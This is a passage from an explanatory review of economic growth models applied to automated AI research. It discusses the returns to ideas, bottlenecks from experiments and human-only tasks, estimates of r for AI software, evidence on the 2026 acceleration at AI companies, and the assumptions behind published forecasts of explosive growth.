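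The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, a ratio that *The Information*, a technology news site, had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the frontier version in particular, because it holds the number of frontier experiments constant, so the estimate depends on changes in headcount. The headcount figures include sales and operations staff as well as researchers.

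The raw version is also suspect because accounting for the size of the frontier models sharply lowered the estimate of σ. If the raw version described research correctly, the estimate should have stayed roughly the same. Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as giving qualitatively similar results, but when they calculated the price of computing power differently, the raw version gave a σ of 0.89, which is on the other side of the theoretical dividing line. In practice this would make little difference for a long time, because with half the budget spent on experiments, the ceiling would be over 300 times the starting level.

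A software intelligence explosion by definition holds hardware fixed, so the prediction depends heavily on whether experiments must grow with frontier models. If they must, and σ is near zero, the ceiling on research is barely above its present level. A developer might avoid this ceiling by no longer training larger models. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, so the same chips could run more and more experiments at that level. If the computing power needed per experiment fell as fast as that needed per AI researcher, the two inputs would grow together, there would be no ceiling, and the explosion condition would again be r above 1, even with σ at zero. This would work only while experiments at a fixed level of ability kept producing useful discoveries.

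AI might also be better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. Whitfill and Wu include a multiplier for this and hold it constant. If AI could learn from tests at a thousandth of full size what people learn from tests at a hundredth, the same chips could run ten times as many useful experiments. That gain would raise the ceiling once, but the ceiling would keep rising if the multiplier kept growing as AI improved.

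### Research tasks that still need people

Whitfill and Wu assume that AI can do everything a human researcher does, which leaves experiments as the scarce input. People themselves may be scarce if AI can do only some of the work. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as a large set of tasks that complement one another. Machines do some of them and people do the rest. (He wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones.)

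In this model, a small improvement in machines speeds up research in proportion to the machines' share of research spending. If a laboratory spends 20% of its budget on AI and other equipment, making that equipment 10% more productive speeds up research by about 2%. The effect shrinks as the machines improve, because a growing share of the budget goes to the people doing the remaining tasks. Extending machines to more tasks, by contrast, increases the effect of later improvements.

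Tadepalli uses a similar model to ask when software progress can sustain an explosion, and separates two kinds of improvement. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is the amount of research output AI produces per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. Doing a familiar task better counts as efficiency, though most people would call it capability. The model holds the number of human researchers and the amount of hardware fixed.

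If efficiency were unlimited, the tasks left to people would still cap research at

ceiling = L_h × (1/share of tasks left to people)^(1/(1−σ))

where L_h is the number of human researchers and σ measures how easily one *task* can replace another. Tadepalli uses 0.61 for σ. Halving the share of tasks left to people then raises the ceiling almost sixfold. Part of this comes from concentrating the same people on half as many tasks, which doubles the labour on each one. The other factor of three arises because fewer slow tasks are left to hold up the rest. Once AI does 90% of tasks, the ceiling is about 370 times what the human researchers could produce alone.

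Research output can reach a high ceiling only if there is enough AI labour. Suppose the available chips supply nine times as much labour as the human workforce. If AI can do half the tasks, research output is 4.2 times what people would produce alone. If it can do 90%, output is ten times as high. Beyond 90%, further capability adds nothing to output, because the laboratory is already using all its labour, human and artificial, as well as it can.

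An explosion therefore has two conditions:

efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

When technology improves by 1%, AI labour per chip rises by η% and the share of tasks left to people falls by μ%. The condition on efficiency is the familiar one for software, since η equals 1 when technology means efficiency. The condition on capability is new. Neither return can make up for a shortfall in the other, so in the long run the lower one determines whether growth speeds up or slows down.

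In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some share of the work, but growth can still explode because the ceiling rises as that share shrinks. If σ and μ are both 0.5, for example, a 1% improvement in technology cuts people's share by 0.5%, which raises the ceiling by 1%. Research can then grow in proportion to technology, as it does in the feedback case with no bottleneck. Aghion and colleagues had emphasised full automation as the route to explosive growth, but in this model explosive growth depends on how fast automation proceeds, even if it is never complete.

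### An explosion in half of the simulations

Tadepalli estimates both returns by comparing how fast AI has improved with how fast the research workforce has grown. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to a pooled estimate that gives half its weight to a study of how quickly the computing power needed to answer graduate-level science questions has fallen. Dividing the natural logarithm of efficiency growth (0.92) by that of staff growth (0.86) gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

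Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so capability is harder to measure. Tadepalli uses the *time horizon* that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes for each new model. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. To turn a longer horizon into a larger share of tasks, he assumes that the amount of work falls with task length according to a power law. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the remaining human work.

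| | Baseline estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The last column comes from 200,000 simulations that draw each input from a range of plausible values. An explosion happens in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability improves fast enough but efficiency doesn't. In 7%, efficiency improves fast enough but capability doesn't, and in the last 7% both fall short. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges that he chose to span the published evidence.

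The finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint holds up better. Efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, whereas learning σ would remove only 2%.

σ matters little in Tadepalli's model but decides the outcome in Whitfill and Wu's. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the scarce input is permanently fixed, so a σ below 1 imposes a ceiling that nothing can raise. In Tadepalli's, progress keeps moving work away from the scarce input. Even if σ were zero, so that no task could replace any other, his baseline figures would give capability returns of about 1.35, because the remaining people would still be concentrating on fewer and fewer tasks.

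The estimate for capability rests on little evidence, though. Tadepalli fitted the power law to the 15 tasks in METR's collection that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while real research projects last months. Fitting the law to tasks of over one hour lowers the share of remaining work that each doubling of the horizon automates from 60% to 30%, and cuts capability returns to about 1.4. If σ were also zero, returns would fall to about 0.5 and there would be no explosion.

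A reduction of about 6% would also be enough to bring efficiency returns of 1.07 down to the threshold of 1. Even if the estimate is right, the explosion would be slow. The simple formula for the date of a singularity puts it about 17 years away if r is 1.07, λ is 1 and efficiency initially grows 2.5-fold a year.

The biggest omission in Tadepalli's model is the computing power needed for experiments, which Whitfill and Wu studied. In his model, computing power only runs AI researchers. He mentions an alternative measure of research input that includes computing power for experiments, which has grown faster than staff. Using this measure would lower efficiency returns to about 0.8. If frontier experiments are a separate bottleneck, meeting both of his conditions would still not be enough.

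### Weak links in the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same reasoning to the production of goods as well as ideas. They call the tasks that hold back the rest *weak links*, and they think these tasks limit output strongly, with σ at 0.3. Part of their evidence comes from estimates of how easily capital as a whole can replace labour, which average 0.3 in one review. The value of σ for individual tasks should be no higher, because the broader estimates also include the effect of switching tasks from people to machines.

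Their other evidence is about computers. A chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to computer equipment has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%. When something becomes abundant and its share of income falls, other inputs are probably limiting how much it can add to output.

The ceiling formula then gives very small gains in output. Software accounts for about 2% of American output. If AI did all the work that software now does, with infinite productivity, output would rise by 2% with σ at 0.5 and by less than 1% with σ at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the tasks a person could do at a computer make up a third of the economy. Infinite productivity at all of them would raise output by less than a fifth.

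Those calculations hold the set of automated tasks fixed. When Jones and Tonetti let the set expand, the results change a good deal, even though they assume a β of 3. The March 2026 version of their paper has two main scenarios. If machines keep improving relative to people as fast as they have in American business over the past 70 years, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people have to do some essential tasks forever.

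Whether growth explodes depends on a measure of overall feedback that works like r in the simpler models. It is 0.95 in the business scenario and 2.06 in the computer one, and Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for it:

feedback ≈ (0.5% + x/(1−σ)) / 3%

The 0.5% is the yearly improvement in people's own productivity, the 3% is the initial growth of output, and x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With σ at 0.3, the feedback exceeds 1 once x is above about 1.75%. The business scenario starts at 1.7% and the computer scenario at 4%. So historical automation has been almost exactly at the threshold, and with σ at 0.5 the same pace would exceed it.

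Jones and Tonetti therefore disagree less than it appears with Davidson and colleagues, who find that fast enough automation overcomes bottlenecks. Both groups broadly agree that a weak link slows growth for as long as a person has to do the task, and that economies grow by automating such tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks since 1950, at least 87% of their productivity growth since then would not have happened. They differ from the more explosive forecasts mainly on how quickly machines will take over the remaining tasks.

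Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that the vast majority of weak links must be eliminated before growth accelerates, which delays the large gains. Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after one of Jones's talks, objects that automation will come sooner. According to the post, the fastest scenario as of July had growth reaching 13% by 2040, but the blogger expects at least 30%.

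Estimates of x differ widely. On Tadepalli's baseline figures, better software alone automates about 69% of the remaining human work in AI research each year, compared with 4% a year for the economy in Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario. Some of that gap is real, because AI research happens mostly on computers, unlike work such as patient care. But both figures are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each one machines were doing in past years. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their lower bound on how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and most of the case for rapid progress in machines disappears.

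The much-discussed question of whether machines will eventually do every task matters little for several decades. Jones and Tonetti compare economies in which machines eventually do everything with economies in which people always keep 3% of tasks. In the long run, growth explodes in the first and falls to 0.5% a year in the second. In the business scenario, though, the two are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

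### When the bottleneck matters more than β

The next table compares how much β and the bottleneck matter for AI software. It shows how many years software takes to improve in the feedback case if it initially doubles every year and λ is 1. The bottleneck is a fixed number of experiments, with s and σ each set to one half.

| β | Three doublings, no bottleneck | Three doublings, bottleneck | Ten doublings, no bottleneck | Ten doublings, bottleneck |
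|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 12 |
| 1 | 3 | 6.6 | 10 | 740 |

Raising β from 0 to 0.2 changes the model from fully endogenous to semi-endogenous, but it delays the third doubling by only about two months when there is no bottleneck. The bottleneck delays it by ten months or more. For a forecaster who thinks that software ideas get harder to find about as slowly as ideas for computer chips, the experiment bottleneck therefore matters more than the choice of family. At a β of 1, both matter, and each increases the delay caused by the other. Ten doublings take ten years without the bottleneck and more than seven centuries with it.

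For the economy as a whole, with β at 3, a shortage of experiments hardly changes the feedback case, because the feedback fades even without a shortage. After 50 years, technology is 1.64 times its starting level with the shortage, compared with 1.73 times without it.

Semi-endogenous forecasts of fast growth are much more vulnerable to bottlenecks when they rely on a growing stock of chips. The earlier figure of 27% a year assumed that AI does all research. Suppose instead that people have to do half of all research tasks, that their number stays constant and that σ is 0.5. Research input can then never exceed four times what those people could do alone, however many chips the world builds. With r at one third, AI would eventually make technology about 1.6 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been, and growth would fade. In a Romer-type model, the same limit on research would still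 allow growth of up to 8% a year indefinitely.

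## Measuring the returns to ideas

In most of these models, whether automated research leads to an explosion depends on whether r exceeds a threshold. Economists can't observe r directly, so they infer it from how fast a technology improved in the past and how fast the research behind it grew.

On a steady path, g = r × n, where n is the growth rate of research input. Therefore

r = g/n

For example, the number of transistors on a computer chip grew by about 35% a year for decades. Trammell and Korinek note that the research workforce grew by only about 7% a year. Dividing 35 by 7 gives an r of 5, so the number of transistors doubled five times for every doubling of research input.

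This calculation assumes that growth was steady. If the growth rate was itself changing at a proportional rate of x a year, the ideas production function gives

r = (g + x/β)/n

Simple division therefore understates r if progress was speeding up and overstates it if progress was slowing down. Correcting the error requires a value for β, which is usually unknown too.

### The economy, chips and chess

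Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb made the best-known estimates in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They measured research input as spending on research divided by the wages of highly educated workers, so that higher pay would not count as more research. They found an r of about 0.32 for the American economy as a whole and of 5 for semiconductors. Ekerdt and Wu's correction for the falling average ability of researchers raises the economy-wide figure to about 0.6, which implies that true research input grew only a little over half as fast as the uncorrected measure.

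The figure for chips may be too high, because it does not account for any help the industry got from advances elsewhere. If half of the improvement in chips came from outside research, such as work on lasers or materials, the industry's own research would account for growth of 17.5% a year, and r would be 2.5. That would still be far above the figure for the economy, so an estimate from one field is a poor guide to another.

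Early estimates for software were close to the threshold for an explosion. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated an r of about 1 for computer chess.

### Estimates for AI software

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed the evidence on AI in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They measured progress by how quickly the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell, and research input by the number of people working in the field. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research input was growing, which puts r above 1.

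The rate of improvement depended heavily on what was measured. The efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, while the doubling time for Go was four months. For language models, training efficiency doubled every eight months by one estimate, with a 95% interval from five to 14. By another estimate, the cost of running a language model of fixed quality halved every 3.6 months, though part of that fall came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of about six months for the efficiency of both training and running.

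These differences are large enough to change whether r exceeds 1. If research input grew 2.3-fold a year, roughly the recent growth rate of OpenAI's staff, a doubling time of 14 months would give an r of 0.7, eight months would give 1.2, and five months would give 2. These figures exclude improvements that let AI do things it could not do before, however much compute it used. Eth and Davidson think such improvements may have mattered more than efficiency gains.

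Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, tried two ways of measuring research input. The first was to count published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language modelling. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that this gave central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 across the three fields. The uncertainty was wide enough to include values below 1.

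Paper counts are a rough proxy for the research effort behind a field's progress, because ideas move between fields. The transformer, the design behind most language models, uses residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision. A count of language papers leaves out that vision research.

Ho and Whitfill's second measure combined staff and computing power at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. In continuously compounded rates, computing power grew by 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and software efficiency by 1.1. They gave computing power a weight of about two thirds, its estimated share of research spending, and staff the remaining third. Research input then grew by

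(2/3 × 1.3) + (1/3 × 0.85) = 1.15

and r is 1.1/1.15, or 0.96. So the measure based on papers suggests that software progress would accelerate, and the measure based on one company's resources suggests that it would slowly fade.

Neither result is secure. OpenAI uses ideas from universities, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly. Counting that research would lower the measured growth of research input and raise the estimate of r. The estimate also assumes that software improved at a constant rate. If the rate had been rising by 20% a year and β were 1, the same data would give an r of 1.13.

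Applying these figures to a software intelligence explosion, in which hardware stays fixed, raises a further problem. If computing power contributes two thirds of research input, and a shortage of it slows research without stopping it, AI researchers contribute only the remaining third. Ho and Whitfill calculate that their estimates should then be divided by three, which puts them all below 1. The other recent estimate, Tadepalli's figure of 1.07 for efficiency, also leaves out computing power for experiments.

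### What the ratio leaves unknown

On a steady growth path, research input grows just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. The historical record can show that these two effects cancelled without showing how strong either was.

With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2. It is also 2 with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25. If software initially doubles every year, the singularity comes after 2.9 years in the first case and 5.8 years in the second. With λ = 0.01 and β = 0.005, r is still 2, but the singularity comes after 288 years.

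In that last case, hiring ten times as many researchers would speed up progress by only about 2%. In practice, this model has a ceiling on growth, even though its r is well above the threshold for an explosion.

Uncertainty about the returns to ideas affects current forecasts. Chan and colleagues, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, calculate that fully automated research could make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the calculation uses a λ of 1.40, a β of 1.01 and an initial software doubling time of 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 24% less time than the one before, and progress is ten times as fast after nine doublings, or 17 months.

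A λ of 1.40 is unusually high, since it means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. If λ were 0.75 and r stayed the same, reaching the tenfold speed-up would take 16 doublings and 30 months. The historical ratio of output growth to input growth fits both values equally well.

### When the number of products grows

If researchers spread out over more products as their numbers grow, dividing g by n does not measure returns to research at all.

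Suppose β is zero, so ideas are not getting harder to find, and the workforce and the number of products both grow by 4% a year. A constant number of researchers work on each product, so its quality improves by 1% a year. Variety adds a quarter of the growth in the number of products, which is another 1%. Technology therefore grows by 2% a year, and an economist who divided 2 by 4 would report an r of 0.5 and wrongly conclude that ideas were getting harder to find.

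The mistake would not show until the workforce grew at a different rate. If the workforce grew by 8% a year, a semi-endogenous model with an r of 0.5 would predict eventual growth of 4%, and the product-proliferation model would predict 3%. If the workforce stopped growing, growth would fall towards zero in the semi-endogenous model but settle at 1% in the product-proliferation model.

Studying one product at a time avoids this confusion but creates another. Bloom and his co-authors found that research productivity has declined for particular products, such as chips and crops. Defenders of fully endogenous growth can accept this evidence, because in their latest models new products keep replacing exhausted ones. To rule out these models, a study would have to show that inventing each new product also takes more research than inventing the last.

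### The acceleration of 2026

AI systems now do part of the research at the leading companies, so recent progress there may offer some evidence about the returns to ideas. The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

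The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) on the news site Bot Mutiny. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

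If METR is right that AI's contribution to research caused most of the speed-up, then software progress was not close to a ceiling in 2025. That would be evidence against the most pessimistic fully endogenous models, at least for software.

The speed-up is much weaker evidence about the value of β. Suppose software had been improving 2.5-fold a year, then doubled its pace for a year and improved 6.25-fold. With λ = 1 and β = 0, research input only had to double. With both exponents at 1, it had to double and then grow another 6.25-fold during the year to maintain the new pace, a 12.5-fold increase in all. Either increase could have happened at a company whose staff, computing power and use of AI were all growing. To choose between the two values of β, somebody would have to measure how much research the AI systems did, in units comparable with human research.

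Anthropic's progress may also have sped up for a less dramatic reason, which is that the company got the same benefit from reasoning training as OpenAI, a year or more later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that developers started training models to reason at length before answering. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), argues that this acceleration happened at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025. Each company's progress sped up once, by a factor of about two.

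If this explanation is right, Anthropic's scores should now rise along a roughly straight line, as OpenAI's did after its own acceleration. If AI research is instead in a feedback loop with r above 1, Anthropic's scores should keep accelerating. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, which leaves less than a year of data for telling the two explanations apart.

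OpenAI's own figures show a much sharper break. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen (here, OpenAI's own code). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after February, seven times as fast.

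gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that needs no help from AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it finally succeeded, it could apply two years of stored-up human research and a large amount of unused computing power at once. The sizes are roughly plausible. Six months at the new pace lowers loss by as much as three and a half years at the old one. Two years of delayed progress would explain more than half of that, and larger training runs might explain the rest. In that case, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

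It is also unclear what pretraining loss corresponds to in the growth models. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which AI models learn to solve science problems and write code. Research on that stage could therefore speed up or slow down without affecting the loss.

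The sharp break in OpenAI's loss does not appear in two broader measures of capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a hypothesis METR published on 5 December that this difference may arise because some models gain more than others from writing longer answers. Until somebody resolves the discrepancy, an economist would find a huge acceleration at OpenAI in 2026 if they measured the technology level by loss, but not if they used the broader measures.

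### How soon could anyone recognise an explosion?

Li and colleagues calculate how long it would take, under nearly ideal conditions, to tell an explosion from steady exponential growth. In their model, improvements arrive at random times and each one multiplies software quality by the same factor. The average wait between improvements stays constant in steady growth but shrinks after every improvement in an explosion.

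The observer sees every improvement as it happens. They know the initial pace and exactly how much it would increase if an explosion were under way. They have to determine only which of the two processes they are watching, with at most a 5% chance of being wrong either way. The table uses Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β and an initial doubling time of about 4.5 months.

| Effect of each improvement on software quality | Improvements the observer must see | Average time until they can decide | Average time left before the singularity |
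|---|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% better | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Twice as good | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Ten times as good | 5 | 24.9 months | 8 or 9 days |

Small improvements give an earlier warning because the observer sees more of them. If progress comes in large steps, random variation in the few waiting times between them can hide the trend. A company that records every successful experiment might therefore recognise an explosion before most of it has happened, while the public, which sees only occasional new models, might not recognise it until progress is ten times as fast.

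Real observers would do worse. Li and colleagues expect someone who did not know the initial pace to need about 60% more improvements, though they have not proved this. If the observer did not know how strong the acceleration would be, no fixed number of observations could guarantee a reliable answer, because a weak enough explosion looks like steady growth over any chosen period.

Weak explosions are quite possible on current estimates. One published 90% interval for r runs from 0.73 to 2.09. Li and colleagues fit a probability distribution to that interval and find a 74% chance that r is above 1. If r is above 1, the singularity has a 50% chance of arriving within about 17 months of full automation, but a 15% chance of taking more than five years and a 7% chance of taking more than ten. Several years of apparently steady growth after full automation would therefore make a high r unlikely,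 but would not show that r was below 1.

An observer who correctly detected acceleration still could not conclude that a singularity was coming. Li and colleagues show that a fixed delay between making an improvement and using it in research keeps the equations from ever reaching infinity. With a three-month delay and the same λ and β, growth eventually becomes double-exponential, and the number of completed doublings itself doubles about every six months.

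### What would separate the models

Growth can accelerate in both families of models, so acceleration alone cannot show which is right. A better test would be to change research input suddenly, hold it at the new level, and observe growth.

Suppose a company's software doubles in quality every year. The company then doubles its research input (people, AI systems and experiments) and keeps it at that level. The table shows how many times a year the software's quality would then double.

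| Model | Immediately | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romer-type (λ = 1, β = 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ideas get harder to find slowly, as in chips (λ = 1, β = 0.2) | 2 | 1.57 | 1.29 |
| λ = 1, β = 1 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| λ = 0.5, β = 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Growth already at its ceiling | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The size of the initial jump gives λ, and the speed at which growth then fades gives β. The third and fourth rows both have an r of 1, so historical averages could not distinguish them, but the initial jump would. To test for product proliferation, the company would also have to keep its researchers on the same number of products. Growth would then stay high if β were zero, and would fade only if the company later spread the extra researchers over new products.

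No AI company is likely to freeze its research budget for two years while racing its competitors. Good records could partly replace a freeze, because research input does not grow perfectly smoothly. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI systems that do research. With those reports, any abrupt shift of a company's chips between research and serving customers would provide a natural experiment.

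Ho and Whitfill propose experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group improves its software. This would help measure both λ and the bottleneck from computing power. They also suggest testing whether improvements found on small models still work on large ones. They doubt that such experiments would settle the debate, partly because few organisations can afford to test ideas at the scale of the largest models.

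The first two values in the table are the hardest to tell apart, and they fall on either side of the line between the two families of models. After a year, they imply rates of 2 and 1.57 doublings a year. Detecting that difference would require measuring a single year's software progress to within about 10% either way, but the 95% interval for the doubling time of language-model efficiency, estimated from 11 years of data, is 5 to 14 months.

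## Which model published forecasts assume and what depends on it

Most forecasters who use growth theory to predict the effects of AI have chosen semi-endogenous equations, in which ideas get harder to find. Some apply them to world output over decades, and others to AI software over a year or two.

### Forecasts of economic growth

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked whether the world economy could grow by more than 30% a year, about ten times its recent rate, at some point before 2100. Davidson compared several theories and gave a probability of about 75% to the semi-endogenous explanation of modern growth, in which incomes have risen steadily because the number of researchers has grown exponentially.

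If that explanation is right, both very slow and very fast growth are more likely. Population growth is slowing, so without AI, income growth should slow too. If AI can replace people in research and production, higher output can pay for more researchers, and growth can explode. Davidson concluded that stagnation and explosive growth were both plausible this century. He found less theoretical support for the roughly steady growth that experts expected. In a survey he cites, their average forecast for growth in income per person up to 2100 was 2.1% a year.

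Theorists have found steady growth surprisingly hard to explain. Most models that produce it require some quantity to take an exact value, such as β = 0, and any deviation makes growth fade or accelerate without limit. Davidson considered a fully endogenous model by Pietro Peretto that avoids this problem because new firms enter at just the rate that keeps growth steady. But the model implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population, and that banning new firms would make output infinite within a finite time.

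Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reviewed a dozen arguments for and against explosive growth, and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Their main model combines a semi-endogenous ideas equation with production by machines and AI workers. If b measures how much output depends on those machines and AI workers, growth is explosive when

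r + b > 1

With r at 0.32 for the American economy, b has to exceed 0.68 for growth to explode. If AI could do every job, doubling the number of factories and AI workers would double output, so b would be 1, well above that threshold.

Erdil and Besiroglu prefer semi-endogenous models because they fit three facts. Growth sped up during the long period when better technology allowed more people to survive. It stopped speeding up in the twentieth century, when population growth slowed. The fastest long-term growth on record has been about 3% a year, close to the fastest population growth. Erdil and Besiroglu call this moderately strong evidence and add that theories in which institutions drive growth also deserve some weight.

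*GATE* (2025) describes a simulation by Epoch AI that covers investment, automation and output in more detail. It has separate ideas equations for hardware and software. Both have the form used here, except that research input is money rather than researchers. (*GATE* and Erdil and Besiroglu write φ for β, although many economists use φ for 1 − β.)

| | λ | β | r per dollar | r per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
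| Hardware | 0.14 | 0.077 | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| Software | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 1.25 |

The two measures of r differ because *GATE* assumes that a 1% rise in research spending buys only 0.35% more research labour. That is reasonable when the money is spent on hiring people, since higher pay does little to create more experts in the short run, but less so when it is spent on renting AI researchers by the hour. This assumption alone moves software from above the threshold for an explosion to below it. Users can raise λ in *GATE* to represent automated research, but the default is conservative.

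The headline growth forecasts are aggressive. In Epoch AI's announcement of the model, also titled *GATE* (2025), growth during automation is 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20% once AI can do 30% of tasks, and can exceed 30% once AI can do 50% to 70% of them. Under the default settings, predicted growth for 2027 was 23%, which they considered extremely unlikely.

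The economy in *GATE* grows because people build more chips and run more AI workers on them. *GATE* omits technological progress outside computing, so most of this growth has little to do with whether ideas there get easier or harder to find. Including that progress would often have produced hyperbolic growth, which is awkward for a simulation that has to add up all future consumption.

*GATE* also cannot represent a software intelligence explosion as forecasters usually describe it. Potlogea and Ho explain that software in the model could improve by several orders of magnitude within a year only if the entire economy grew by something like 1,000% a year. Research input is a share of the economy's spending, so it cannot grow rapidly while the rest of the economy stays much the same.

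### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of progress in AI software alone usually hold the number of chips fixed. Ord finds that several recent models start from Jones's semi-endogenous equation and then make research labour proportional to the software's efficiency. This gives the feedback case, in which the pace of progress varies as A^(λ−β). Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden model a more gradual version, in which human researchers work alongside AI systems that do a growing share of the work.

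The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, focuses on when automation will arrive. Its model predicts the date of an "Automated Coder", defined as AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version of the model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective computing power such a system would need. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. The next update used an improved model and shortened the group's forecasts only slightly.

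Dates like these depend mostly on current trends in AI abilities and computing power. The choice between growth models has more influence on what forecasts predict for the period when AI does most of the research.

The calculation by Chan and colleagues covers that later period. They estimate that progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months and using exponents averaged from Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI research. At that pace, progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

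The average λ of 1.40 and average β of 1.01 give an r of about 1.4, but the central estimates of r for the three fields range from 1.2 to 1.9. With β still at 1.01, a tenfold speed-up would take about 9 months if r is 1.9 and about 31 months if r is 1.2, before considering bottlenecks.

Chan and colleagues also estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to run roughly 20 million AI researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million, if expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than today's. Leading AI companies employ only thousands of human researchers, so full automation could increase the research workforce at least a thousandfold.

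The 17-month calculation leaves out this jump and starts from the present pace of progress. With a λ of 1.40, a workforce a thousand times as large would, implausibly, make progress about 16,000 times as fast from the first day. Economists have tested these equations against growth of a few per cent a year, and Chan and colleagues warn that they may not hold for enormous amounts of research labour. Some problems have to be solved in sequence, and hardware speed is limited.

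### Why forecasters share an equation

Trammell worried in 2025 that people forecasting the effects of AI had anchored too much on semi-endogenous growth. His examples included Davidson's 2021 report, Epoch AI's simulation and his own survey with Korinek. Several of these forecasters know one another's work well, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be.

Trammell attributed this partly to which researchers happened to be interested. Charles Jones, the main proponent of semi-endogenous growth, has also long been interested in AI and the distant future. Several influential researchers, including Davidson and Trammell, find the theory compelling. But a large share of growth theorists prefer models in which a growing workforce spreads over more products.

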